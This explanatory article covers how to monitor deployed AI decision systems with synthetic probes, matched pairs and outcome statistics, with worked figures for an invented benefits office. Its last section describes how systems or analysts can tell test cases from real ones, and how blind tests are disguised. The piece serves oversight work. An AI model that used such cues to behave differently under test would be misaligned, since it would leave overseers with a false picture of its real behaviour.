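# Monitoring deployed AI decision systems with synthetic test cases and outcome statistics

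## What is being monitored, and what counts as a deviation

Monitoring a deployed AI decision system means checking whether a system already in use decides cases the way it should. A *decision system* is an AI system that takes in a case and returns a decision or a draft of one. It includes the prompts, settings and serving software (the programs that carry a case to the model and the answer back). The case can be a claim for benefits, a loan or job application, a patient in a triage queue, a reported post or a legal dispute. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a post-deployment surveillance plan.

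### Three systems in service

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system handles two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, and the association trained it on its own past construction awards, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence and check the system's summaries of them. The system then analyses the issues and drafts an award, the ruling that will bind the parties. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, signs it and issues it. The parties never see the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, so only the human arbitrator can notice problems in it.

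Nevada's employment department has a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, using the hearing record and the relevant law. A human referee must sign off on each ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that drafting takes five minutes and human review another 10 to 30. The department first tried the tool on old appeals, where it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director says these faults are gone. The contract with Google asks for a 90% success rate, where a success is a decision that state workers judge correct.

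The third system is a group of AI systems that private companies use to help review requests for medical procedures. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people, began a programme called WISeR in six states, where doctors now ask for approval before certain procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The document sets no such requirement for approvals, so a system could wrongly approve requests without a clinician reviewing them.

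When a person must sign each decision an AI system drafts, monitoring is easier because their corrections leave a record. The American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) lists these edits as a means of ongoing review. But the number of edits depends on both the quality of the drafts and how carefully people review them. If arbitrators change fewer drafts this year than last, the drafts may have improved, or the arbitrators may have stopped reading closely. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points to behavioural research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. An overseer can't tell which explanation is right from the signed decisions alone, but keeping the drafts as well at least lets someone else re-examine a sample of them.

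A decision system runs as one *version* at a time, meaning a fixed combination of model, prompt, settings and serving software. Changing any of the four creates a new version, even if its displayed name stays the same. Nevada's trials show why the definition covers more than the model. Although a wrong citation may well come from the model, a missed document could just as easily come from the software that feeds documents to it.

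The *baseline* is the recorded behaviour that an overseer compares later behaviour against. A *deviation* is a systematic difference between how the system decides and its baseline or stated rules. One odd ruling is weak evidence of a deviation, because a language model can answer the same case differently on two runs.

### Changes in the cases and changes in the system

The example here is an invented benefits office, loosely like Nevada's, where an AI system drafts the decision on every claim and an official signs it. The office receives 20,000 claims a month and approves 60% of them. Most claims are simple, but some involve complications such as irregular income or disputed dates.

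| | Claims a month | Approval rate | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims (70%) | 14,000 | 72% | 10,080 |
| Complex claims (30%) | 6,000 | 32% | 1,920 |
| All claims | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

One small district sends 200 of the 20,000 claims, and its approval rate is also 60%.

Suppose that next month the office approves only 56% of claims. A large employer with messy payroll records may have closed, raising complex claims from 30% to 40% of the total. The system still approves 72% of simple claims and 32% of complex ones, which gives 8,640 plus 2,560 approvals, or 56%. This is an *intake change*, in which different cases arrive but the system stays the same. Alternatively, the mix of claims may be unchanged, but a new version of the system approves only about 19% of complex claims, which also gives an overall rate of 56%. This is a *system change*, in which the same case would come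 out differently, and about 800 people a month lose an approval that the old version would have given them.

Let *x* be the facts of a case and *d* the system's decision. Then p(*x*) is the share of cases with facts *x*, and p(*d* = approve | *x*) is the chance that the system approves such a case. The approval rate is the sum of p(*x*) × p(*d* = approve | *x*) over all values of *x*. An intake change alters p(*x*), while a system change alters p(*d* | *x*).

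The machine-learning literature has its own vocabulary for change, and it does not line up neatly with this one. It works with *y*, the right answer to the case, where *d* is the answer the system gives. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift:

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs p(*x*) changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A clinic starts to see older patients.
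- *Label shift*: the share of each right answer p(*y*) changes, but the cases behind each answer look as they did before. More patients have flu in winter, and a patient with flu looks much the same as in summer.
- *Concept drift*: the right answer for the same input, p(*y* | *x*), changes, while the inputs do not. A new medical guideline calls for treatment where the old one advised waiting.

All of these are changes in the world around a fixed model. Covariate shift and label shift are forms of intake change. The list omits system changes, which makes sense because Dolin and colleagues write about predictive models and deliberately exclude language models. An office that rents its model from a provider also has to consider changes to the model itself.

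Concept drift is awkward to classify because a system can match its baseline while deviating from its stated rules. Suppose the legislature raises the income limit for benefits on 1 July and nobody updates the prompt. The system still decides each case exactly as it did in June, so it matches its baseline, but it now breaks its stated rules by refusing people who qualify under the new limit.

### Faults present from the first day

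A system that has refused valid claims since launch has not drifted. Its results look the same each month, so a monitor that only compares present results with past ones will never raise an alert.

WISeR shows how easily a baseline could include a system's early faults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and has published about 1,000 pages of them. By its account, one contractor, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Another, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was fully working. An overseer who used those first months as the baseline would treat refusing more than half of all requests as normal at Virtix. At Innovaccer, if the plan went ahead, the first refusals would look like a malfunction.

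The refusal rates cannot show whether Virtix's refusals were wrong. EFF is a critic of the programme, and some procedures may deserve a high refusal rate. After complaints from providers, CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson quotes that letter in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* and notes that the correspondence does not establish that patients lost necessary care. Determining whether refusals were wrong requires checking individual requests against the coverage rules. CMS has promised regular audits of this kind because it wants its contractors' decisions to match Medicare's coverage criteria, regardless of their past decisions.

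Past human decisions make a better baseline than a system's own first weeks, and both Nevada and the American Arbitration Association tested their systems on completed cases before launch. But those decisions may themselves be biased. The American Arbitration Association's benchmark is human parity rather than "theoretical perfection". If human arbitrators have undervalued some type of claim for years, a system that always agrees with them will pass the test and keep undervaluing it. Gorer raises the same concern about training on past awards, which may contain biases that the system then reproduces.

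Rules cannot always replace past decisions as the standard for judging a system. Two careful arbitrators may award different sums over the same delayed building, with no rule that determines which is right, and earlier awards may then be the best standard available. But statute settles much of what a benefits office decides, through income limits, deadlines and required documents. The office can write test cases whose answers follow from these rules and check on day one that the system gets them right, before treating anything as a baseline.

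It also has to decide how many errors it will accept. Nevada's 90% standard would allow the invented office 2,000 wrong drafts a month. If about 2,000 drafts were wrong every month, comparisons over time would not reveal the problem.

### Probes and population statistics

An overseer can send the live system invented cases, called *probes*, to see how it decides them. The overseer can also compute *population statistics*, which are figures covering many real decisions, such as approval rates by group.

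Because the overseer writes the probe, its facts are known, and so is the right answer where the rules are clear. A probe can therefore expose a fault on the first day. The overseer can also send the same probe again next month, which holds *x* fixed, so a change in intake cannot affect the result. For example, in the month when approvals fell to 56%, the office could have sent 100 complex probes that resembled its real complex claims. The system would still have approved about 32 of them if only the mix of claims had changed, but about 19 if a new version had become harsher. The overseer can also send a *matched pair*, two probes that are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's name, to see whether that attribute alone changes the outcome.

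But probes only cover the cases their author thought of. If the system misreads one employer's payslips and no probe contains such a payslip, the probes won't reveal the error. The overseer can also learn about real claims from probes only if the system treats both the same way, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. The expected answers can also go out of date. After the change in the income limit, a probe with the old expected answer will pass a system that wrongly applies the old limit.

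Population statistics cover every real case, including the kinds that nobody anticipated. The misread payslips could show up as a drop in approvals among that employer's former staff, if somebody breaks the figures down by former employer. But the statistics usually don't include the right answer for each case. Dolin and colleagues describe true labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable. This is also true for benefits, where a wrongly refused claimant may never appeal. Without the right answers, a change in a rate doesn't show whether the cases or the system changed.

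Outcome statistics also require many decisions. By EFF's count, two WISeR companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, which is plenty to analyze. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. With no outcomes to count, anyone checking the live system then would have had to send it invented disputes.

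### False alarms, missed deviations and the standard error

Even if neither the system nor the flow of claims changes, the approval rate will vary from month to month because different people apply. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. If we treat the claims as independent, the standard error for an approval rate *p* over *n* claims is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At an approval rate of 60%, this gives about 0.35 percentage points for the whole office, with 20,000 claims, and about 3.5 points for the small district, with 200 claims.

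Suppose the overseer raises an alarm whenever a month's rate is more than two standard errors from 60%. That means a rate outside roughly 59.3% to 60.7% for the office, or outside roughly 53% to 67% for the district. Even if the system hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an alarm in about 5% of months. This is the *false alarm rate*, or how often a monitor signals a deviation when there is none. A monitor can also miss a real deviation. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a deviation of a given size, and is undefined unless that size is specified.

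If the true approval rate falls by four points, to 56%, the alarm on the office's figure is practically certain to go off within the month. In the district, the same fall is barely larger than ordinary variation, so the alarm has only about a one in five chance of going off. Widening the limits would reduce false alarms but make the alarm even less likely to detect the fall, and narrowing them would do the opposite.

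With enough claims, even a trivial change will trigger an alarm. Dolin and colleagues therefore build a tolerance into their test. They write M₀ for the model's performance before deployment, M₁ for its performance afterwards and τ for the largest loss the operator will accept. The test signals a problem only when the data show that M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ. Somebody has to choose τ, because statistics cannot determine it. In the benefits office, that means deciding whether a loss of one percentage point, or 200 approvals a month, is acceptable.

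They also warn that average figures can hide a decline in a particular subgroup. If the small district's approval rate drops from 60% to 50%, 20 more of its people go without benefits each month, but the office's overall rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is less than a third of the overall rate's standard error, so an alarm on that rate is hardly more likely to sound than in any other month. An alarm on the district's own rate would catch the drop about four times in five.

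## Building synthetic cases and scoring the answers

The small district sends only 200 claims a month, so an overseer who counts real decisions may need months to detect a moderate fault. Probes avoid this wait because the overseer can write hundreds in a day. The hard parts are writing probes that show how the system handles real claims and deciding which answers count as wrong.

### Kinds of probe

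The simplest probe is a fixed case that the overseer sends repeatedly on a schedule. Software teams call this synthetic monitoring. *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes an online car marketplace where a scripted user logged in to the live service every five minutes, searched, and marked two cars as favourites. If the favourites counter did not show two, the test failed, and a failure in an important feature could alert the engineer on duty. The team attached a marker to each test request so that other services left it out of their usage figures. A benefits office needs a similar marker, since invented claims would distort its approval rate and might trigger payments. But if the decision system can read the marker, it can distinguish the probe from a real claim.

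If the system uses a language model, the overseer first has to know how much its answers vary between runs. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, repeatedly submitted identical nameless résumés to 13 model versions on eight consumer AI platforms and asked for a score out of 100. On one résumé, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores was 29.5% of their mean. The benefits office should therefore send each fixed case several times when it records its baseline, and store the share of approvals for each case.

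To find faults present from the start, the office needs cases whose answers follow from the rules, such as a claimant whose income is one dollar over the limit. Webster made cases with known answers for hiring by pairing résumés with the wrong jobs. For a human-resources manager job, GPT-4o gave 83 to the suitable candidate, 61 to a team manager from a bank's call centre and 24 to a finance manager. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok 3 had also given applicants for that job the same score whatever their names, because it was barely assessing them, so a test for bias alone would have made it look like one of the best systems.

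A matched pair varies an attribute that shouldn't affect the decision. The overseer can also change a fact that *should* matter and check that the decision moves the right way. If a claimant's declared income rises, approval should never become more likely. If the claimant supplies a missing payslip, an approval should not turn into a refusal. A system that approves everyone would pass every matched pair, but it would fail once the overseer raised a claimant's income far enough that the rules required a refusal. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an audit of AI résumé screening that uses both kinds of test, changing the evidence of an applicant's qualifications as well as the order of presentation and the identity cues.

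### Scoring without an agreed answer

Many of the office's complex claims have no agreed answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is right. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends metamorphic testing, a technique from 1998. The tester needs to know only whether and how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way, not what the correct output is.

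Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such an expectation as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here *f* is the system, the *x*s are cases, R_i is a relation between the cases and R_o is a relation between the answers. Whenever R_i holds, R_o should hold too. For a matched pair, R_i is "*x*₂ is *x*₁ with another name" and R_o is "the decisions are the same". The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether *x*₁ deserves approval. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which one relation can involve both inputs and outputs. That would cover a rule such as "each extra dollar of income reduces the weekly payment by 50 cents".

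Relations save money because, once the office has written one, it can apply it to any number of generated cases without paying anyone to label them. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. About 18% of the tests violated their relation, but when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. In many of the others, the automatic rewriting had changed the meaning of the text, or both answers were acceptable. The same could easily happen with benefits. If a rewriting tool changes "I was let go" to "I left", a dismissal becomes a resignation, and the system may be right to change its decision. Somebody should read a sample of the violations before the office treats their number as evidence of a fault.

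Relations also miss errors that affect both answers equally. If the system applies last year's income limit to everyone, matched claimants will get the same wrong decision. So the office still needs cases with known answers, even if it can write them for only part of its work.

Drafted rulings are also difficult to compare, because two drafts never match word for word. Terragni's group compared texts with an automatic similarity score, which added a possible source of error to the test. It seems safer to extract from each draft the outcome, the sum and the rule cited, and compare those.

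### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an overseer sends many matched pairs, each with one version naming a member of group A and the other a member of group B. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision carry no information about which group the system favours. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the A version succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the B version does. If the system favours neither group, each disagreeing pair is like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should be close. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

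χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

When there is no real preference, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the test to 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Three of the models show the range of results:

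| Model | Only White name gets yes | Only Black name gets yes | Gap in yes rate | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points, favouring White names | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points, favouring Black names | 143 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 points, favouring Black names | 0.6 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. An office that changes models could replace one bias with its opposite, and would miss the new bias if it tested only for the old one.

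GPT-5.4-mini has no detectable preference, yet it decided 1,775 pairs differently, about 7% of the total and more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely answer every time, so the names probably caused many of these differences, though in no consistent direction. To check this, an overseer could also send pairs of identical applications and measure how often the decisions differ. An applicant who loses an interview because of an arbitrary reaction to a name has a legitimate complaint, even if another applicant gains an interview the same way. McNemar's test only detects a net preference, so it makes sense to also report *b* + *c*, the number of pairs decided differently.

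The same arithmetic works when each probe is sent in two different months. In the earlier example, the benefits office sent 100 complex probes, and approvals fell from about 32 to 19 under a harsher version. If 15 probes went from approval to refusal and two went the other way, χ² is (13 − 1)²/17, or about 8.5, which is strong evidence of a change. If the office had written 100 new probes for the second month, the same fall would be only about 2.1 standard errors, because the two sets of cases would also differ.

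For small counts, the overseer can calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If six pairs disagree, the probability that all six go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. For five pairs it is about 6%, so five or fewer disagreeing pairs can't produce a result below the usual 5% threshold.

### Matched mortgage applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) built its pairs from real 2023 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused and reported, as the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires. All the applications came from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The second version of each application replaced the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, and kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same. This gave 8,373 pairs across five states. Four small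 open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, approved or refused every application and chose reasons for refusal from the nine standard codes that lenders use.

Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often in most comparisons. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

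The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. Among New York pairs in which it refused both versions, it gave "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the matching applications from White neighbourhoods. "Other" gives an applicant little to act on, and a monitor that recorded only the decisions would have missed the difference. The benefits office should therefore score the reasons in its drafts as well as the outcomes.

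Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6. The office has to test a corrected prompt like any other new version.

These figures are poor estimates of what happens at a real lender. The applications contained no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and the researchers used a prompt format that most of the models were not trained on. The applications in each pair also differ in two fields, because the neighbourhood's relative income changes along with its minority share. Agarwal and colleagues limited the income difference by accepting only neighbourhoods whose income measure was within 10% of the original's. Income therefore probably explains little of a 20-point gap, but it could matter for smaller gaps.

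Changing only one thing is harder still in free text. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The researchers then separated the cues on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained only a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Real résumés combine such cues, so the full gap is still relevant, but an overseer who attributed all of it to the name would try to correct for names and miss the effect of the descriptive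 words.

The system also has to detect the cue. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8% of the time. If a system doesn't detect the attribute, a matched pair will show no gap, but that is weak evidence of how the system treats people whose background is obvious.

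### Generating cases and measuring coverage

Templates are the easiest way to produce probes. Gao and colleagues filled in a standard applicant profile from lists of names, schools and employers. Templates let testers control every fact, but the cases all look alike. Agarwal and colleagues instead altered real records, which keeps more of the unusual combinations of facts found in real applications. Altering records also raises privacy questions, and a careless edit can create an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of work history.

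A language model can write more varied cases, but it can also introduce unintended differences between them. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, point out that a model asked to write one résumé for a woman and another for a man may also change their apparent qualifications. To avoid this, they first generate a neutral résumé and then add one attribute to it. They also advise using different model families to write and score the résumés, because a model may favour text in its own style.

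*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool that generates test cases in table form. It learns how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns are related, so it won't generate married teenagers if the original data contain none. Users can override what it learns. For example, if 60% of past claimants were men, they can ask for equal numbers of men and women to see how the system would handle a population it hasn't yet been used on.

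AITEST can also measure *coverage*, or how much of the system's behaviour the probes exercise. It builds a decision tree that imitates the system's answers. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income below the limit, documents complete, dates in dispute", and the tool spreads its cases evenly over the paths. The overseer can then see which paths have no probes. But the tree can only branch on columns in the data. If no column records a payslip's layout, probes could cover every path and still miss the misread payslips from the earlier example.

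Probes spread evenly over the possible cases are good for finding faults but bad for estimating how often they occur. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated and real questions put to a system that answers from a collection of documents. The generated questions were spread over the whole collection, while the real ones were concentrated on a few pages. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal to answer. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. The benefits office could keep two sets of probes, one spread evenly and another that matches its intake of 70% simple and 30% complex claims.

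### 3S Testing

Synthetic cases can also help when an overseer has real cases with known answers, but too few from one group. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called 3S Testing. The overseer trains a generator on the whole real test set, including the right answers, then uses it to produce many new cases from the small group and measures the decision model's accuracy on those.

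When a group has only a dozen real cases, chance dominates its accuracy figure. Synthetic cases make the estimate steadier, even though they add no new real cases, because the generator also uses patterns from the rest of the data. This method assumes that those patterns partly hold in the small group, which introduces some error. To show how uncertain the result is, the researchers can train several generators from different random starting points and look at the spread.

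They tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, using a much larger set of real cases to establish the true accuracy. For groups defined by two attributes at once, such as young women, the estimates had an average error of 11.90 with synthetic cases and 20.29 with the real test set alone. In another experiment, they trained models on US cancer records and tried to predict their accuracy on British patients, using only summary information about those patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.023 with synthetic cases and 0.258 with the unadjusted US test set.

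According to the paper, the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases, and also when there are many. Borrowing may also lead an overseer to miss a problem in the small district's claims that has a local cause, because a generator that has learned mostly from other districts may not reproduce it. I expect borrowing to work best where the group is small but otherwise ordinary.

### Whether synthetic cases are easier than real ones

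A system may do better on synthetic cases than on real ones. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four AI models grade 224 real high-school mathematics answers and 224 written by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from the experts' by two points or more on 28.7% of the real answers but only 12.8% of the synthetic ones. The other three models also did worse on real answers. A second human grader re-marked 50 real answers and never differed from the first by as much as two points, so ambiguous marking rules don't explain the gap. The students' mistakes were much more varied than the synthetic ones, which fell into a few predictable patterns.

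In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests. Most of the items followed the rules for a valid question, and researchers often preferred the model's edits to human ones. But AI models scored higher on the new versions, and their ranking changed. A set of synthetic probes can therefore be too easy even if each probe is valid.

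Synthetic cases can also be harder than real ones. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models generally did worse on synthetic images than on real photographs, perhaps because the synthetic ones had oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A benefits office that fills its test cases with bizarre claims could overestimate its system's error rate.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier deliberately trained to label synthetic pictures of bears and big cats correctly and real ones wrongly. Tests on synthetic images alone would not have exposed the problem. For models trained in the ordinary way, though, higher error on synthetic images tended to accompany higher error on real ones. A rise in the probe error rate is therefore worth investigating, but a 2% error rate on probes doesn't mean 2% on real claims. To learn how the two rates compare,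 the office has to have people check a sample of real decisions.

### How many probes to send

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of cases, and the overseer draws *n* probes at random from the same kinds of case. The chance that every probe misses the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

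| Share of cases affected | Probes needed | Affected claims a month at the office |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |

The formula can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the error rate when no probe fails. If 300 probes produce no errors, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For *n* probes without an error, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. Even after 300 probes without an error, the benefits office could still be getting almost 200 wrong drafts a month. If three of the 300 probes fail, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

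All of this assumes that the probes are independent, and probes from the same template usually aren't. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings. A standard correction divides the total number of probes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of probes per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the office writes 30 templates, makes ten probes from each and finds a correlation of 0.5, its 300 probes provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. A run with no errors would then put an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate, or 1,000 claims a month.

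## Test cases that cannot be told from real ones

An error limit calculated from 300 probes applies to real claims only if the system decides a probe the way it would decide a real claim with the same facts. If the system can tell that a claim is a probe, the overseer may learn only how it behaves under test.

Laboratories that analyse blood, drugs and fingerprints have long experience of this problem. Their tests can be declared, so that the analyst knows the sample is a test, or blind, with the sample disguised as ordinary work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study in which the US Centers for Disease Control gave medical laboratories both kinds. Most laboratories scored perfectly on the declared tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. When they knew a sample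 was a test, they gave it to their most experienced staff, analysed it repeatedly or sent it to another laboratory.

Knowing that a case is a test doesn't always make a decider more accurate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a declared test from 2023 in which firearms examiners compared bullets. The examiners wrongly reported a match in nearly 20% of the harder comparisons, while such tests usually produce error rates of 1% or less. None of the questioned bullets came from the known gun, but some examiners had assumed that a test must contain a match. An overseer therefore can't assume that a result from a recognised test is the best the decider can do.

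Blind testing is still unusual. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that only 10% of US forensic laboratories did any in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002.

### Measuring how well probes blend in

The person who wrote a probe is a poor judge of whether it looks real. A better measure is how well the best available classifier can separate probes from real cases. The classifier may be a trained program, a language model or an experienced official. It gives each case a suspicion score, and these scores are summarized by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen probe scores higher than a randomly chosen real case. At 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance, and at 1 it ranks every probe above every real case.

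The benefits office could take 500 probes and 500 real claims, train a classifier to tell them apart using half of each, and test it on the rest. With 250 of each in the test, chance can easily move the AUROC by 0.05 either way, so a result of 0.53 would be no evidence of a difference, while 0.65 would be strong evidence. The office could then look at which features the classifier used, repair the probes and try again. A result near 0.5 shows only that this classifier failed. The decision system may be better at telling probes from real claims, so it makes sense to try several classifiers and go by the most successful one.

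Probes have to be compared with real cases of the same kind, for example borderline probes with real borderline claims. A set of probes spread evenly over the rules contains far more borderline incomes than the real intake does, and a classifier would tell the two sets apart by that difference even if every probe looked exactly like a real claim.

None of this requires the system to have any notion of a test. Suppose the probes contain no spelling mistakes, and the system approves tidy claims more readily than messy ones. The probes will then mislead the overseer just as they would if the system had identified them as tests. (The company running a system can also pick out an auditor's queries and treat them specially, which needs other remedies.)

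### Blind samples in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center does laboratory work mainly for the city's police. Outside the federal laboratories, Mejia and colleagues knew of no stronger blind testing programme than Houston's when they wrote. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre's quality division submitted 973 blind samples between September 2015 and the end of 2018. The laboratory completed 901 of them in that period, all satisfactorily, and its analysts recognised 51 as tests.

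| Type of work | Completed | Spotted | Share spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms, blind cases | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Firearms, second examinations | 40 | not hidden | |

Before sending any test cases, the division studied what ordinary submissions looked like. It gave each invented case a police case number generated close to the date of the supposed offence, a name from a name-generating website and a street address within the city. For blood tests, staff bought tubes with a known alcohol content, removed the supplier's label and packed them in the same kit that police officers use. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division told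 them each time, so that they would not deny knowing about the case if an analyst rang with a question.

Analysts still noticed small signs that a case was a test. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers were in the same batch. Two analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same drug and saw that their readings were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold one, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. In response, the division wrote more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and stopped giving similar drug samples to neighbouring analysts. It also replaced purchased drug standards with street drugs that the police were about to destroy.

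Many of these clues were in the paperwork and in how a sample arrived. A benefits office could make the same mistakes by numbering its test claims consecutively or making all their payslips from one template. Mejia and colleagues add that analysts know which drugs come from which neighbourhoods and which officers make only large seizures. An invented claim similarly has to be plausible for its district and employer.

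The figure of 51 is hard to interpret. An analyst who suspects a test has to report it and give reasons, and receives a gift card if right or pays $1 if wrong. The count leaves out analysts who guessed correctly but kept quiet, and it includes lucky guesses. One examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Forty of the 901 were second examinations that the firearms examiners knew about, and without them the share spotted rises from 5.7% to 5.9%.

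More seriously, Hundl and colleagues don't report how many real cases analysts wrongly named as tests. Analysts who named one case in 17 at random would catch about 6% of the tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a smaller Dutch police study with the same gap, in which firearms examiners identified three of 21 tests hidden among 779 real cases. Those examiners did have a good reason, though, because each of the three requests contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which was unusual in real requests.

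### False identities and uncertain answers

A fingerprint test is more realistic if a database search can find a match. The administrator of Houston's local fingerprint database let the laboratory enter five sets of prints from staff volunteers under invented names. But state and federal databases already held the staff's prints, taken when the laboratory hired them. The division therefore presented these tests as burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, for which examiners search only the local database. Managers also assigned most of the comparison cases, so that no examiner would repeatedly see the same invented person.

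For DNA, the laboratory instead kept the tests out of the national database, CODIS. Analysts first check each unknown profile against an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, which stops test profiles before they reach CODIS. This protects the national records, but it means the tests don't cover the database search. In firearms work, police normally enter cartridge cases into a national ballistics database before the laboratory receives them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) explains that the division skips this step and imitates the packaging that the step would have produced.

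If the benefits office's system checks wage records, an invented claimant with no wage history will stand out. To add a false history, the office would need permission from whoever keeps those records and a way to stop it from reaching the tax authorities. An office with only a few false identities would also have to reuse them, and a system that keeps past claims could match the repeats.

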